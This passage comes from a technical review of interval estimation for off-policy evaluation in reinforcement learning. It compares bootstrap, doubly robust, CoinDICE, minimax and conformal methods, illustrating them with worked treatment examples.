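Good overlap doesn't make the bootstrap reliable in a small dataset. With a single record, every resample is identical and the interval is a single point. Kostrikov and Nachum measured the problem on Frozen Lake, a simulated grid where the agent slips as it walks towards a goal and some moves end the episode. The behaviour policy was the target policy with some random actions, and they drew 200 datasets of each size. Coverage was close to the nominal level in large datasets but far below it with fewer than 50 episodes. Most of the importance-sampling intervals in the same test had coverage far too low or far too high.

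Their remedy for poor overlap is *regularization*, which mixes the data with the default in place of a sudden switch between them. If $\hat\mu(s,a)$ is the share of records with state $s$ and action $a$, and $\hat r(s,a)$ is their average reward, the regularized reward is

$$\hat r_\kappa(s,a) = \frac{\hat\mu(s,a)\,\hat r(s,a) + \kappa\, r_{\text{default}}}{\hat\mu(s,a) + \kappa}$$

and the transition probabilities get the same treatment. The constant $\kappa$ determines how much data it takes to outweigh the default. The estimate now changes smoothly, so the bootstrap is valid without any condition on overlap. But it is valid for the regularized value, which may be far from the policy's true value.

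In the hospital with one treated patient, $\kappa = 0.001$ gives an estimate of about 0.50 whether or not the patient is in the resample. This removes the jump, but the interval is now narrow around 0.50 and still misses 0.70. If 20% of patients had received the drug, the same $\kappa$ would move the long-run estimate only from 0.700 to 0.699. Regularization does little harm when overlap is good, but the estimate comes mostly from the default when overlap is poor.

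Kostrikov and Nachum's remedy for small datasets is to add noise to the rewards before resampling. They add two copies of each record to the dataset, one with a higher reward and one with a lower reward. Each reward changes by a quarter of the rewards' standard deviation, which raises the overall variance of the rewards by only about 4%. But the noise also makes rewards vary in states where the recorded rewards are all the same, which ordinary resampling can't do.

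On Frozen Lake, this noise brought coverage in small datasets close to the nominal level, usually slightly above it, but it also widened the intervals. No theory supports adding so little noise. The amount that Kostrikov and Nachum give as sufficient would be more than 1,200 times the largest possible reward at this task's discount of 0.999. A quarter of a standard deviation therefore can't be assumed to be right for other problems.

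They also tried both remedies on three simulated robots, using neural networks with and without weight decay, a standard form of regularization. Without weight decay, some of the FQE intervals were so far off that they fell entirely outside the plotted range. With it, the intervals were more stable, but on one robot the strongly regularized model-based intervals missed the true value. These results come from five seeds per setting, far too few to check whether the intervals achieve 95% coverage.

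### Do the steps of an episode have to stay together?

Kostrikov and Nachum's proof treats transitions as independent draws, but the steps of one episode depend on each other. Hao and colleagues argued that resampling transitions separately gives the wrong error distribution, so they resampled whole episodes. For FQE with a linear model, they proved that resampling episodes reproduces the true error distribution as the number of episodes grows. The proof requires that the model can represent the rewards and the result of every FQE update.

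Their main evidence against transitions comes from two small simulated tasks. In cliff walking, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, and in the other task a taxi picks up and delivers passengers. They compared the 90% intervals from each method with one based on the true error distribution:

| Task | True error distribution | Resampled episodes | Resampled transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walking | −20.44 to −19.74 | −20.40 to −19.74 | −20.52 to −19.58 |
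| Taxi | 2.49 to 3.82 | 2.45 to 3.73 | 2.01 to 4.09 |

The intervals from transitions are 34% and 56% too wide. Hao and colleagues report using at least a million episodes and conclude that the error would never disappear. But the widths are hard to reconcile with that many episodes. When the data come from the target policy or one close to it, a 90% interval 0.70 wide after a million episodes would imply a standard deviation of about 200 in single-episode returns. Yet the average return in this task is about −20, and a fall subtracts only 50 from the return and ends the episode. The intervals almost certainly come from far fewer episodes, so the excess width could be a small-sample effect.

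The theory also suggests that it is. Wang and colleagues give the large-sample variance of FQE for a finite number of states, with a separate model for each time step:

$$\text{Var}(\hat J) \approx \frac1n \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\left(\frac{\mu_t^\pi(s_t,a_t)}{\mu_t^D(s_t,a_t)}\right)^2 \text{Var}\left(r_t + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\mu_t^\pi$ and $\mu_t^D$ are the probabilities of each state-action pair at step $t$ under the target and behaviour policies, and $V_{t+1}$ is the target policy's value from the next step on. The formula adds the variances of single steps, without covariances between steps. Hao and colleagues' own formula also multiplies errors only when they come from the same transition.

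In a large dataset, resampling transitions should give the same variance as resampling episodes because of the Markov assumption. Under this assumption, the difference between what happens next and what is expected given the current state and action averages zero, whatever happened earlier. These differences are therefore uncorrelated across steps, even though the steps of an episode depend on each other.

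That argument fails if the recorded state leaves something out. Suppose each of ten steps contributes a surprise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the surprises are uncorrelated, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.32. If an unrecorded illness gives every pair of surprises a correlation of 0.5, the sum's standard deviation is 0.74. Resampling transitions would still give 0.32, so the interval would be less than half as wide as it should be. Resampling episodes would preserve the correlation, but it would not correct any bias that the missing information causes in FQE.

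In small datasets, resampling transitions individually can also leave the estimator without data on what follows a state that the policy can reach. Suppose the data contain a single visit to some state, with one transition into it and one out of it. A resample of episodes includes both or neither, but a resample of transitions includes only the one into the state about 23% of the time. The estimator then has to use a default for that state. This would explain why resampling transitions gives intervals that are too wide in small datasets and about right in large ones.

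### From 50 trajectories to 500

Wang and colleagues compared all three resampling units in their own version of cliff walking, in which every step costs 1 and a fall costs 50. The target policy was nearly optimal, and the data came from a similar policy with some random actions. Each cell shows the interval coverage and mean width at the 95% level:

| Trajectories | Episodes | Transitions | New trajectories from a model |
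|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.93 / 944 | 0.99 / 2,370 | 0.72 / 687 |
| 100 | 0.99 / 67 | 1.00 / 264 | 0.86 / 96 |
| 200 | 0.94 / 5.6 | 0.90 / 5.5 | 0.88 / 5.6 |
| 500 | 0.93 / 3.5 | 0.95 / 3.5 | 0.95 / 3.5 |

Each figure comes from 100 datasets, so a measured coverage near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.02. By 500 trajectories, there is no real difference between the methods. If resampling transitions were wrong in the large-sample limit, the gap should persist. These results support Kostrikov and Nachum on large samples in Markov problems, and Hao and colleagues' practical advice on small samples.

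None of the methods is useful at 50 trajectories. Resampling 50 episodes collected with the target policy gave intervals about 10 wide, so an average width of 944 rules out almost nothing. The coverage of 0.93 looks respectable only because coverage does not account for width.

The average width probably does not describe a typical interval either. In a separate test with 50 trajectories, Wang and colleagues compared the bootstrap's variance estimate with the true variance. When they resampled episodes, the middle half of the errors lay between 551.8 and 554.1. Such similar errors suggest that the true variance was roughly 555 and that the bootstrap estimate was only a few units in most datasets. Most of the true variance would then come from a few datasets that give wildly wrong estimates of the policy's value, and an analyst with an ordinary-looking dataset would see no sign of them.

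Wang and colleagues' cliff-walking results do not support their conclusion that their model-based method consistently outperforms resampling episodes in small off-policy samples. With 50 trajectories, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value 72% of the time, and its 75% intervals only 37%. It did better in their other test problem, which has two states and ten steps. With 50 trajectories there, its intervals were 28% narrower than those from resampling episodes, and coverage was similar, at 89% and 91%.

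All three methods have proofs of correct coverage in the limit. The model-based proof requires the behaviour policy to have a positive probability of reaching every state and action that the target policy uses. That probability doesn't depend on the number of trajectories collected, so an analyst can't use this condition to judge whether the dataset is large enough. Hao and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for more than 50 episodes, which fits the results on their own version of cliff walking and roughly fits those on Frozen Lake. In Wang and colleagues' version of cliff walking, the intervals were still too wide to use with 100 episodes.

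The number of episodes can also be the wrong measure of sample size. Su and colleagues tested another version of the model-based bootstrap on 1,000 simulated datasets from RiverSwim, in which an agent swims against a current through six states, with 1,000 resamples per dataset. With at least 500 recorded steps (ten episodes of 50 steps), its 95% percentile intervals contained the true value about 92% to 97% of the time. Intervals from resampled episodes did substantially worse.

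With ten episodes, the episode bootstrap has only ten units to resample, while the model can be fitted to all 500 steps. RiverSwim also has just 12 state-action pairs, so most of them appear many times in the data. Coverage was weakest for the pairs that the behaviour policy rarely reached. Su and colleagues also assumed that the rewards were known, so they only had to estimate the transitions.

When episodes are complete and reasonably numerous, resampling them is safer because it doesn't depend on the recorded state being complete. With a few long episodes or with fragments, simulating new trajectories makes better use of the data, provided the Markov assumption is credible. With either method, it helps to count how many resamples had to use a default and to plot all the resampled estimates. If the estimates form separate clusters, or a few lie far from the rest, the quantiles depend on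 gaps in the data, and the analyst should not base a decision on the interval.

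## Intervals from estimated value functions and visitation ratios

Some methods compute an interval from estimates of the target policy's value function and its visitation ratios. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) also estimates the value function. The visitation ratios measure how often the target policy would visit each state and action, relative to how often they appear in the data. From these two estimates, the methods compute an interval using either a standard error or an optimization. They don't need the bootstrap's hundreds of refits to resampled datasets or importance sampling's product of one weight per decision.

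### One ratio in place of a product

Suppose that each day patients are either well or ill, and doctors treat a random half of them. A treated patient is well the next day with probability 0.8 and an untreated one with probability 0.4, whatever their state today. On the first day 60% are well, and under the doctors' policy the share stays at 60%. Each day a patient is well gives a reward of 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The target policy treats everyone, so 60% of its patients are well on the first day and 80% on every later day. Its value is 0.78, compared with 0.60 for the doctors' policy.

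The *visitation ratio* divides the target policy's discounted share of decisions in each state and action by the share in the data:

$$\omega(s,a) = \frac{\mu^\pi(s,a)}{\mu^D(s,a)}, \qquad J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_D\left[\omega(s,a)\,r\right]$$

| State and action | Target policy's share | Share in the data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well, treated | 0.78 | 0.30 | 2.6 |
| Ill, treated | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.1 |
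| Well or ill, untreated | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Only days in good health earn a reward, so the formula gives 10 × 0.30 × 2.6 × 0.1 = 0.78. No ratio exceeds 2.6, however long the patients stay, whereas the product of per-step weights would double each day for a patient treated every day.

The analyst doesn't know the target policy's shares, but can work them out from how patients move between states. The policy's discounted visits to a state come either from patients who start there or from patients who arrive from another day. For every function $f$, this implies

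$$\mathbb{E}_D\left[\omega(s,a)\left(f(s,a) - \gamma f(s',\pi)\right)\right] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(s_0,\pi)\right]$$

where $f(s,\pi)$ is the average of $f(s,a)$ over the target policy's actions. With $f = 1$ everywhere, the example gives $0.3\,\omega_{\text{well}} + 0.2\,\omega_{\text{ill}} = 1$. With $f = 1$ for well patients only, it gives $0.084\,\omega_{\text{well}} - 0.144\,\omega_{\text{ill}} = 0.06$. The solution is 2.6 and 1.1. With many states, the usual approach is to pick a class of functions $f$ and search for the ratio whose worst violation of the equation is smallest. The equation does not contain the behaviour probabilities, so it also works when nobody logged them. Researchers are still adding ways to estimate the ratio, among them *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026).

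How much the ratio helps depends on what the analyst is willing to assume. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, derived the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples under three sets of assumptions. For 100 patients followed for 100 days each, their formulas give:

| Assumption about the process | Smallest standard error |
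|---|---|
| The next state may depend on the whole history | No useful limit; it grows exponentially with follow-up |
| Markov, but the probabilities may differ from day to day | 0.012 |
| Markov, with the same probabilities every day | 0.0054 |

If follow-up increases to 1,000 days, the middle figure stays at 0.012 and the last falls to 0.0017. When the probabilities are the same every day, all 10,000 transitions help estimate the same few quantities. Otherwise, the precision depends on the number of patients. Knowing the behaviour probabilities does not lower any of these limits.

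A doubly robust estimator with whole-trajectory weights does not get this benefit, even if its value model assumes the same probabilities every day. According to Kallus and Uehara, the better value model does not change the estimator's variance in large samples, so the benefit requires weights that use the assumption.

### The doubly robust score and its standard error

Kallus and Uehara combine the ratio with a value function in an estimator they call double reinforcement learning. Each recorded transition gets a score:

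$$\psi_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat Q(s_0,\pi)\right] + \frac{\hat\omega(s_i,a_i)}{1-\gamma}\left(r_i + \gamma \hat Q(s'_i,\pi) - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\right)$$

This has the same structure as the doubly robust estimator for one decision, with the visitation ratio as the weight and the model's error on one transition in the bracket. The average score estimates the policy value, and a 95% interval is

$$\hat J \pm 1.96\,\frac{\hat\sigma_\psi}{\sqrt n}$$

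where $\hat\sigma_\psi$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $n$ is the number of transitions. In the example, the true value function is 0.82 for a well patient and 0.72 for an ill one. With the true ratio and value function, the scores are:

| Transition | Share of records | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Well, treated, well the next day | 0.24 | 1.25 |
| Well, treated, ill the next day | 0.06 | −1.09 |
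| Ill, treated, well the next day | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Ill, treated, ill the next day | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Untreated | 0.50 | 0.78 |

They have mean 0.78 and standard deviation 0.54, so 10,000 transitions give an interval of about ±0.011. Weighting the rewards by the true ratio, without a value function, would give a standard error more than twice as large even if the transitions were independent.

The formula has no term for correlation between successive days of one patient, although those days are not independent. As with resampled transitions, it doesn't need one if the state is complete and $\hat Q$ is correct, because the errors on different days are then uncorrelated. Kallus and Uehara also assume *mixing*, which means that the process's dependence on its past fades reasonably quickly. Under that assumption, even one long trajectory is enough.

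The formula also treats the distribution of starting states as known. If the analyst has to estimate it from the same 100 patients, this contributes a standard error of 0.0049 and raises the total from 0.0054 to 0.0073. Longer follow-up would not reduce the error from the starting states. Mobile health studies can have very few patients. *Deeply-Debiased Off-Policy Interval Estimation* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2021) mentions a diabetes dataset with only six, and recommends that in such cases the analyst specify the starting distribution by hand. The interval then describes the policy's value for that chosen distribution.

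### Cross-fitting and the product of two errors

A flexible model can fit its own training data too closely. In the extreme case, $\hat Q$ matches every recorded target exactly, all the brackets are zero, and the formula reports a standard error of zero. *Cross-fitting* prevents this:

1. Split the patients at random into two halves.
2. Estimate $\hat\omega$ and $\hat Q$ on each half separately.
3. Score each half with the functions from the other half.
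4. Average all the scores and compute their standard deviation.

When there is only one long trajectory, Kallus and Uehara divide it into four blocks of time and score each block with functions estimated on a block that is not next to it. Without this cross-fitting, their proof needs limits on model complexity that many machine-learning methods may not satisfy.

The interval also treats $\hat\omega$ and $\hat Q$ as the true functions, much as Pei and colleagues held their FQE models fixed for the sepsis interval. Ignoring the errors in these estimates is harmless only if they have little effect on the average score. With this score, their effect is roughly the product of the two errors.

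Suppose $\hat\omega$ is 2 for every treated patient, which ignores that the policy changes how many patients are well, and $\hat Q$ is zero. The estimate is then 0.60. The table shows what happens as both functions move towards the truth:

| $\hat\omega$ for well, treated patients | $\hat Q$ as a share of the true $Q$ | Estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0 | 0.600 | −0.180 |
| 2.30 | 0.5 | 0.735 | −0.045 |
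| 2.54 | 0.9 | 0.778 | −0.0018 |
| 2.60 | any | 0.780 | 0 |
| any | 1 | 0.780 | 0 |

Halving both errors cuts the bias to a quarter. When $\hat Q$ is 10% too low, the direct method alone gives 0.702, while the doubly robust estimate is off by 0.0018.

Even a bias this small matters when the dataset is large enough. If the functions stay at 2.54 and 0.9, the 95% interval contains the true value in about 93% of datasets with 10,000 independent transitions, but in only about 5% of datasets with a million. The estimated functions therefore have to become more accurate as the dataset grows. Kallus and Uehara require the product of their two errors to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$, which happens if each error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. If the analyst has to estimate the behaviour probabilities to build the ratio, errors in those estimates count as part of the ratio's error.

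Double robustness alone does not guarantee a valid interval. If only the estimated value function or only the estimated visitation ratio converges to the truth, the bias may shrink no faster than the standard error, and the interval can then miss the policy's true value too often at every sample size.

### Removing more of the bias

The $n^{-1/4}$ condition can be hard to meet. Shi and colleagues give the error of a neural-network value function as roughly $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of state variables and $\beta$ measures how smooth the true function is. With ten variables and $\beta = 2$, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/7}$, which is too slow to meet the condition. They expect the visitation ratio to be even harder to learn.

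They show the consequences in a problem with three states arranged in a circle. They added random errors of known size to the true value function and ratio instead of fitting models, and tested 90% intervals in 200 simulated datasets per setting. The double reinforcement learning interval had the right coverage when the errors shrank like $n^{-1/2}$, but not when they shrank like $n^{-1/4}$ or $n^{-1/6}$.

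They fix this by correcting $\hat Q$ before putting it into the doubly robust score. That score corrects the average value over the starting states, and the same idea can correct the predicted value of any single state and action. This requires a *conditional visitation ratio*, which compares the data with the target policy's visits after it starts from that state and action.

In the example, suppose $\hat Q$ and the conditional ratio are both 10% too low. After the correction, $\hat Q$ is only 1% too low, and with $\hat\omega$ at 2.54 the bias falls from 0.0018 to 0.00018. The bias is now roughly the product of three errors, and the estimate converges to the truth if any one of the three functions does. The analyst can repeat the correction. If the errors in $\hat Q$, the conditional ratio and $\hat\omega$ shrink like $n^{-\alpha_1}$, $n^{-\alpha_2}$ and $n^{-\alpha_3}$, an estimator with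 $m-1$ corrections needs

$$\alpha_1 + (m-1)\,\alpha_2 + \alpha_3 > \tfrac12$$

If all three exponents are 1/7, two corrections are enough. But each correction adds some variance in finite samples, and the computation grows exponentially with $m$ because repeated corrections combine every transition with every other.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, a cart-and-pole balancing task, and on a simulator modeled on the diabetes data. Most settings used 20 trajectories of 300 or 200 steps, again with 200 simulated datasets each. Their intervals reached nominal coverage in every setting and were slightly wider than those from double reinforcement learning, whose coverage fell short. Step-by-step importance sampling gave much wider intervals, and its bootstrapped version still missed the true value too often.

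Applying one correction gave almost the same results as applying two. An analyst with a single dataset can't measure how fast the errors shrink, but can check how far another correction moves the interval. If it moves by much of its width, the bias is too large to ignore. This check depends on the conditional ratio, which is a function of two states and two actions and the hardest of the three functions to estimate. Shi and colleagues did not examine how accurate their estimate of it was.

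### CoinDICE

CoinDICE, by Dai and colleagues, gets its endpoints from optimization instead of a standard error. It asks how far the estimated value could move if the recorded transitions had slightly different frequencies. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Complete the records.** Add to each transition a starting state $s_0$ and actions $a_0$ and $a'$ that the target policy would take in $s_0$ and $s'$.
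2. **Set the constraints.** Choose features $\phi(s,a)$ and require the following quantity to average zero over the data:
$$\Delta = (1-\gamma)\,\phi(s_0,a_0) + \omega(s,a)\left(\gamma\,\phi(s',a') - \phi(s,a)\right)$$
This is the equation for the visitation ratio, with the features in place of all possible functions $f$.
3. **Bring in the value function.** Give each constraint a multiplier and form $\ell = \omega(s,a)\,r + \beta^\top\Delta$. At the solution, $\beta^\top\phi$ is the value function and $\ell$ is $1-\gamma$ times the doubly robust score.
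4. **Let the data weights vary.** Replace the equal weights $1/n$ by weights $p_i$ whose divergence from equality is at most $\xi/n$. For a 95% interval $\xi$ is 3.84, the 95% quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.
5. **Solve two problems.** The lower endpoint is the smallest value that any allowed set of weights can produce, and the upper endpoint is the largest. Dividing both by $1-\gamma$ puts them on the usual scale.

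For example, suppose 60 of 100 patients survived, and we measure divergence by the average of $(np_i-1)^2$. Counting each survivor as 0.84 of a patient and each death as 1.24 gives the lowest survival rate within the limit, 50.4%. Counting survivors as 1.16 and deaths as 0.76 gives the highest, 69.6%. The ordinary normal interval is the same, 60% ± 9.6%. In reinforcement learning, changing the weights also changes the transition frequencies, so the ratio and value function must change too. CoinDICE updates both within the two optimizations, whereas a bootstrap would need a new fit for every resample.

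The single degree of freedom keeps the interval narrow. Older results for problems of this kind use one degree of freedom per constraint, so with 20 constraints the quantile would be 31.4 instead of 3.84, and the interval would be almost three times as wide.

The large-sample theorem assumes independent transitions, a unique solution and features that can represent the value function. If the features can't represent it, the value that CoinDICE converges to is too high by at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest error of the best available approximation. At a discount of 0.99, that factor is 200. Dai and colleagues assume this approximation error is zero, so their interval accounts only for sampling error.

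They also prove a finite-sample version, but they found it conservative and used the large-sample one in their experiments. For 10,000 transitions, the finite-sample formula would require a $\xi$ of about 450, even with the simplest possible function classes and its unspecified constants set to zero. That would make the interval over ten times as wide as the large-sample one.

Dai and colleagues tested the method with 200 trials per setting:

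- **Two-armed bandit.** The target policy chose the better arm with probability 0.95, the behaviour policy with probability 0.55. Coverage was close to nominal. Student's t and the bootstrap also did fairly well, except with little data, but their intervals were wider.
- **FrozenLake.** This is the slippery grid from the bootstrap experiments, changed so that the agent restarts at random instead of stopping. Noise in the behaviour policy reduced its value to 0.24, compared with 0.74 for the optimal policy. Trajectories had 100 steps.
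- **Taxi.** The task has 2,000 states, and trajectories had 500 steps.

On FrozenLake and Taxi, CoinDICE had more accurate coverage and narrower intervals than Student's t, the bootstrap and an empirical Bernstein bound. The other three methods all used step-by-step importance weights, which do badly over hundreds of steps, and CoinDICE was not compared with other methods based on visitation ratios. With 200 trials, a measured coverage near 95% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Coverage was less accurate in another test, on a simulated robot arm, where the reference value was computed from the estimators' own output. Dai and colleagues suspect that the optimization had not fully converged.

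CoinDICE did much worse in tests by Shi and colleagues, where its intervals were the narrowest of all but their coverage was well below nominal in every setting. They attribute this to the assumption that transitions are independent. That may not be the whole explanation, because the FrozenLake and Taxi data also came from long trajectories, and at the true solution the errors of successive steps are uncorrelated. CartPole and the diabetes simulator have continuous states, so errors in the fitted functions or incomplete optimization could also have contributed.

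### When the function class is wrong

Every interval so far assumes that the chosen models can represent the functions it depends on, or at least approach them as data accumulate. *Minimax value intervals*, which Jiang and Huang proposed in 2020, measure the error that arises when the models can't. For any candidate ratio $\omega$ and value function $q$, let $L(\omega,q)$ be the average doubly robust score with unlimited data. It equals the policy value if either function is correct. So if the true value function is in a class $\mathcal Q$, the policy value must lie between the smallest and largest $L(\omega,q)$ over that class, whatever ratio the analyst uses.

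In the example, let $\mathcal Q$ contain all multiples of the true value function from 0.8 to 1.2:

| $\omega$ for well, treated patients | Interval |
|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.624 to 0.936 |
| 2.00 | 0.744 to 0.816 |
| 2.54 | 0.776 to 0.784 |
| 2.60 (correct) | 0.780 |

A better ratio gives a narrower interval, and the analyst can search for the ratio that makes it narrowest. The method also works in reverse, with a class of ratios that contains the true one and a single value function chosen by the analyst. But if $\mathcal Q$ contained only the multiples from 0.5 to 0.8, the interval for a ratio of 2 would run from 0.690 to 0.744 and exclude the true value.

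Dai and colleagues say that these intervals cover approximation error, whereas CoinDICE covers statistical error. More data will not narrow these intervals, and an analyst who computes one from a small dataset can't give it a confidence level, because it does not allow for sampling error.

One way to account for sampling error is to keep every value function that the data do not rule out. Zanette and Wainwright (2022), in *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, test each candidate by averaging its errors over the data with various weights. For example, one test might average the errors over treated patients who were well. The true value function's errors average to zero apart from noise, so a candidate with a large average error fails. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest policy value among the candidates that pass.

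They prove that the interval contains the policy value with the chosen probability, and they also bound its width. However, the thresholds are loose and contain unspecified constants. With 10,000 transitions, 100 candidates, all multiples of the true function, and the single test just mentioned, setting the constant to 1 gives an interval from 0.39 to above 1. The normal interval was 0.78 ± 0.011.

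Feng and colleagues (2021) also start from a set of value functions that pass such tests, and bound the policy value in two ways. The *primal* upper bound is the highest policy value in the set. The *dual* bound starts from a weight function $g$. Write $\delta_i(q)$ for the error of $q$ on transition $i$, which is the bracket in the doubly robust score, and suppose the tests limit its weighted average to $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$ for every $g$. Any $q$ that passes then satisfies

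$$\mathbb{E}\left[q(s_0,\pi)\right] \;\le\; \max_{q'\in\mathcal Q}\left\{\mathbb{E}\left[q'(s_0,\pi)\right] + \frac1n\sum_i g(s_i,a_i)\,\delta_i(q')\right\} + \varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$$

The inequality holds for every $g$, and a good choice is close to $\omega/(1-\gamma)$. The resulting bound is the upper end of the minimax value interval plus an allowance for sampling error.

The dual form is safer when the optimization stops early. Stopping before finding the best $g$ only makes the upper bound higher than necessary, provided the inner maximization is solved exactly. That maximization has a closed-form solution for functions defined by a kernel, a standard measure of similarity between states. In the primal problem, stopping before finding the maximum makes the reported upper bound too low, so it may exclude the true value.

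The class $\mathcal Q$ still has to contain the true value function. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Shift-Aware Off-Policy Interval Estimation*, criticize earlier kernel-based intervals for this assumption. Their interval includes both the bias from an inadequate model of the ratio and the sampling error, and they find that reducing one tends to increase the other. For example, a larger neural network can represent the ratio better, but it can also fit more chance patterns in the data. Their method aims to separate the two errors so that the analyst can reduce both.

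Zhou and colleagues also assume little about the data. Each reward and next state must follow the environment's rules given the current state and action, but the states and actions can come from any mixture of unknown policies, including ones that adapted to earlier results. A penalty on ratios far from 1 also lets the analyst be more cautious about policies that differ greatly from the data.

*Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020) computes the worst and best policy values that can result when the recorded actions and next states in each state shift by a limited distance. With a small limit, the interval between these values covers sampling error. A larger limit can also allow for changes in the environment, such as moving to a hospital whose patients respond differently from those in the records. The method doesn't require mixing, but it applies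 only to a finite number of states.

### Why calibrated value predictions are not enough

An analyst might hope to check the fitted value function directly. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a test that borrows from weather forecasting, where it should rain on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. A value function $v$ is *Bellman calibrated* if, among all states with the same prediction, the prediction equals the average reward plus the discounted next prediction under the target policy:

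$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r + \gamma\,v(s') \mid v(s)\right]$$

If the predictions are not calibrated, the analyst can group states with similar predictions, replace each group's predictions with the average of the right-hand side, and repeat until the predictions settle. This corrects predictions that rank states well but are on the wrong scale. In one simulation where the rewards had changed since the main dataset was collected, recalibrating on 100 recent transitions cut the mean squared error of the predictions by 37%.

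A calibrated value function can still give an inaccurate policy value. In the example with well and ill patients, suppose $v$ predicts 0.60 for everyone, so that all states fall into one group. The group's average reward is 0.06. Since 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.60, $v$ is perfectly calibrated, but the policy's value is 0.78.

The error arises because the check averages over the states in the data, where 60% of patients are well. Under the target policy, 80% would be well after the first day, and a prediction that ignores the patient's state can't reflect that. Van der Laan and Kallus split the possible error into a calibration part and a part due to information missing from the predictions. Recalibration can remove only the calibration part. They describe Bellman calibration as a minimal requirement, not a guarantee of accuracy.

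Their benchmark test shows the same limitation. They trained 220 neural value functions for a simulated hopping robot, covering 11 target policies and 20 random splits of the data. The best recalibration method reduced calibration error by 21% but reduced the error in the estimated policy value by only about 2%.

Even an accurate value function does not provide an interval, because calibration doesn't measure how much the estimate would vary between datasets. An analyst who recalibrates $\hat Q$ still needs a visitation ratio and a standard error, or one of the other methods. A failed calibration check is more informative than a passed one because it reveals a systematic error in the value function, which could bias any interval that relies on it.

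### Assumptions, data and computation

All the methods in the table assume that the recorded state is complete. They also need overlap to give useful intervals.

| Method | Main further assumption | Data | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reinforcement learning (Kallus and Uehara) | Product of the two errors shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$ | Many transitions; one long trajectory can do | Fit both functions on each part of the data |
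| Deeply debiased interval (Shi and colleagues) | All three errors shrink, at any rate | As above | Also fit a conditional ratio; cost grows quickly with each correction |
| CoinDICE (Dai and colleagues) | Features can represent the value function | Many independent or nearly independent transitions | Two minimax optimizations |
| Minimax value interval (Jiang and Huang) | One of the two classes contains the truth | So many transitions that sampling error is negligible | Two minimax optimizations |
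| Primal and dual bounds (Feng and colleagues) | Kernel class of known size contains the value function | Any sample size; transitions may depend on each other | Optimization over weights for each endpoint |
| Combined interval (Zhou and colleagues) | Allows an imperfect model of the ratio | Any sample size; any mixture of behaviour policies | Optimization with neural networks or kernels |
| Robust intervals (Wang, Gao and Zha) | Finite number of states; action probabilities known or well estimated | Trajectories without a mixing condition | Repeated worst-case value updates |

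When there are thousands of transitions and the state has a few variables, the double reinforcement learning interval is a sensible starting point because it takes the least computation and is the easiest to check. To check it, the analyst can refit both functions with a different kind of model. If the estimate moves by more than the standard error, the debiased version may help.

With a few hundred transitions, large-sample formulas are hard to justify. Finite-sample bounds are safer, but they may be too wide to support a decision, and they can narrow slowly as the data grows. Wang, Gao and Zha point out that the intervals from a 2020 kernel method by Feng and colleagues narrow only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving their width takes 16 times as much data.

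## Intervals for one starting state, one episode or the worst outcomes

Every interval so far describes a policy's average return. Suppose that under one treatment policy every patient gains nine months of good health, while under another 90% gain ten months and 10% gain none. Both policies have a value of 9. If 10,000 patients have followed the second policy, the standard deviation between patients is 3 months and the standard error of the average is 0.03, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 8.94 to 9.06. But no patient under that policy gains nine months, and a 95% *prediction interval* for the next patient's return has to run from 0 to 10.

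### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns the output of any predictive model into prediction intervals. Zhang, Shi and Luo (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, review the common split version. If the records come from the policy of interest, a 90% interval takes five steps:

1. Divide the patients at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. On the training set, fit a model $\hat\mu(s)$ that predicts a patient's return from the starting state.
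3. For each of the $m$ calibration patients, compute the score $|G_i - \hat\mu(s_i)|$, the size of the model's error.
4. Sort the scores and let $q$ be number $\lceil 0.9(m+1)\rceil$ from the bottom.
5. For a new patient in state $s$, report $\hat\mu(s) \pm q$.

With 19 calibration patients, $q$ is the 18th smallest score. A new patient from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that the new score is no larger than $q$ is 18/20. The argument works for any sample size and any model, since a bad model only widens the interval. With fewer than nine calibration patients, the score needed in step 4 doesn't exist, so the interval is infinite.

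The 90% is an average over patients. Suppose the 10% of patients who gain nothing are those with kidney failure, and the model predicts ten months for everyone. With many calibration patients, an 80% interval is "exactly ten months". It is right for 90% of patients, more than the required 80%, but wrong for every patient with kidney failure. The analyst can calibrate separately on patients with kidney failure if there are enough of them, but can't do this for every combination of 60 or 200 features. Zhang and colleagues describe their intervals as reliable from any initial state, but the coverage in their theorems is also an average over the starting states of new patients.

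### Weighting for a different policy

If clinicians' decisions produced the records, a patient treated under the target policy does not come from the same population. Weighted conformal prediction gives calibration patient $i$ the share

$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j=1}^m w_j + w_{\text{new}}}$$

of the total weight. The new patient's own share goes to an infinitely large score, and $q$ is the 90% quantile of this weighted set. Equal weights give back the ordinary rule.

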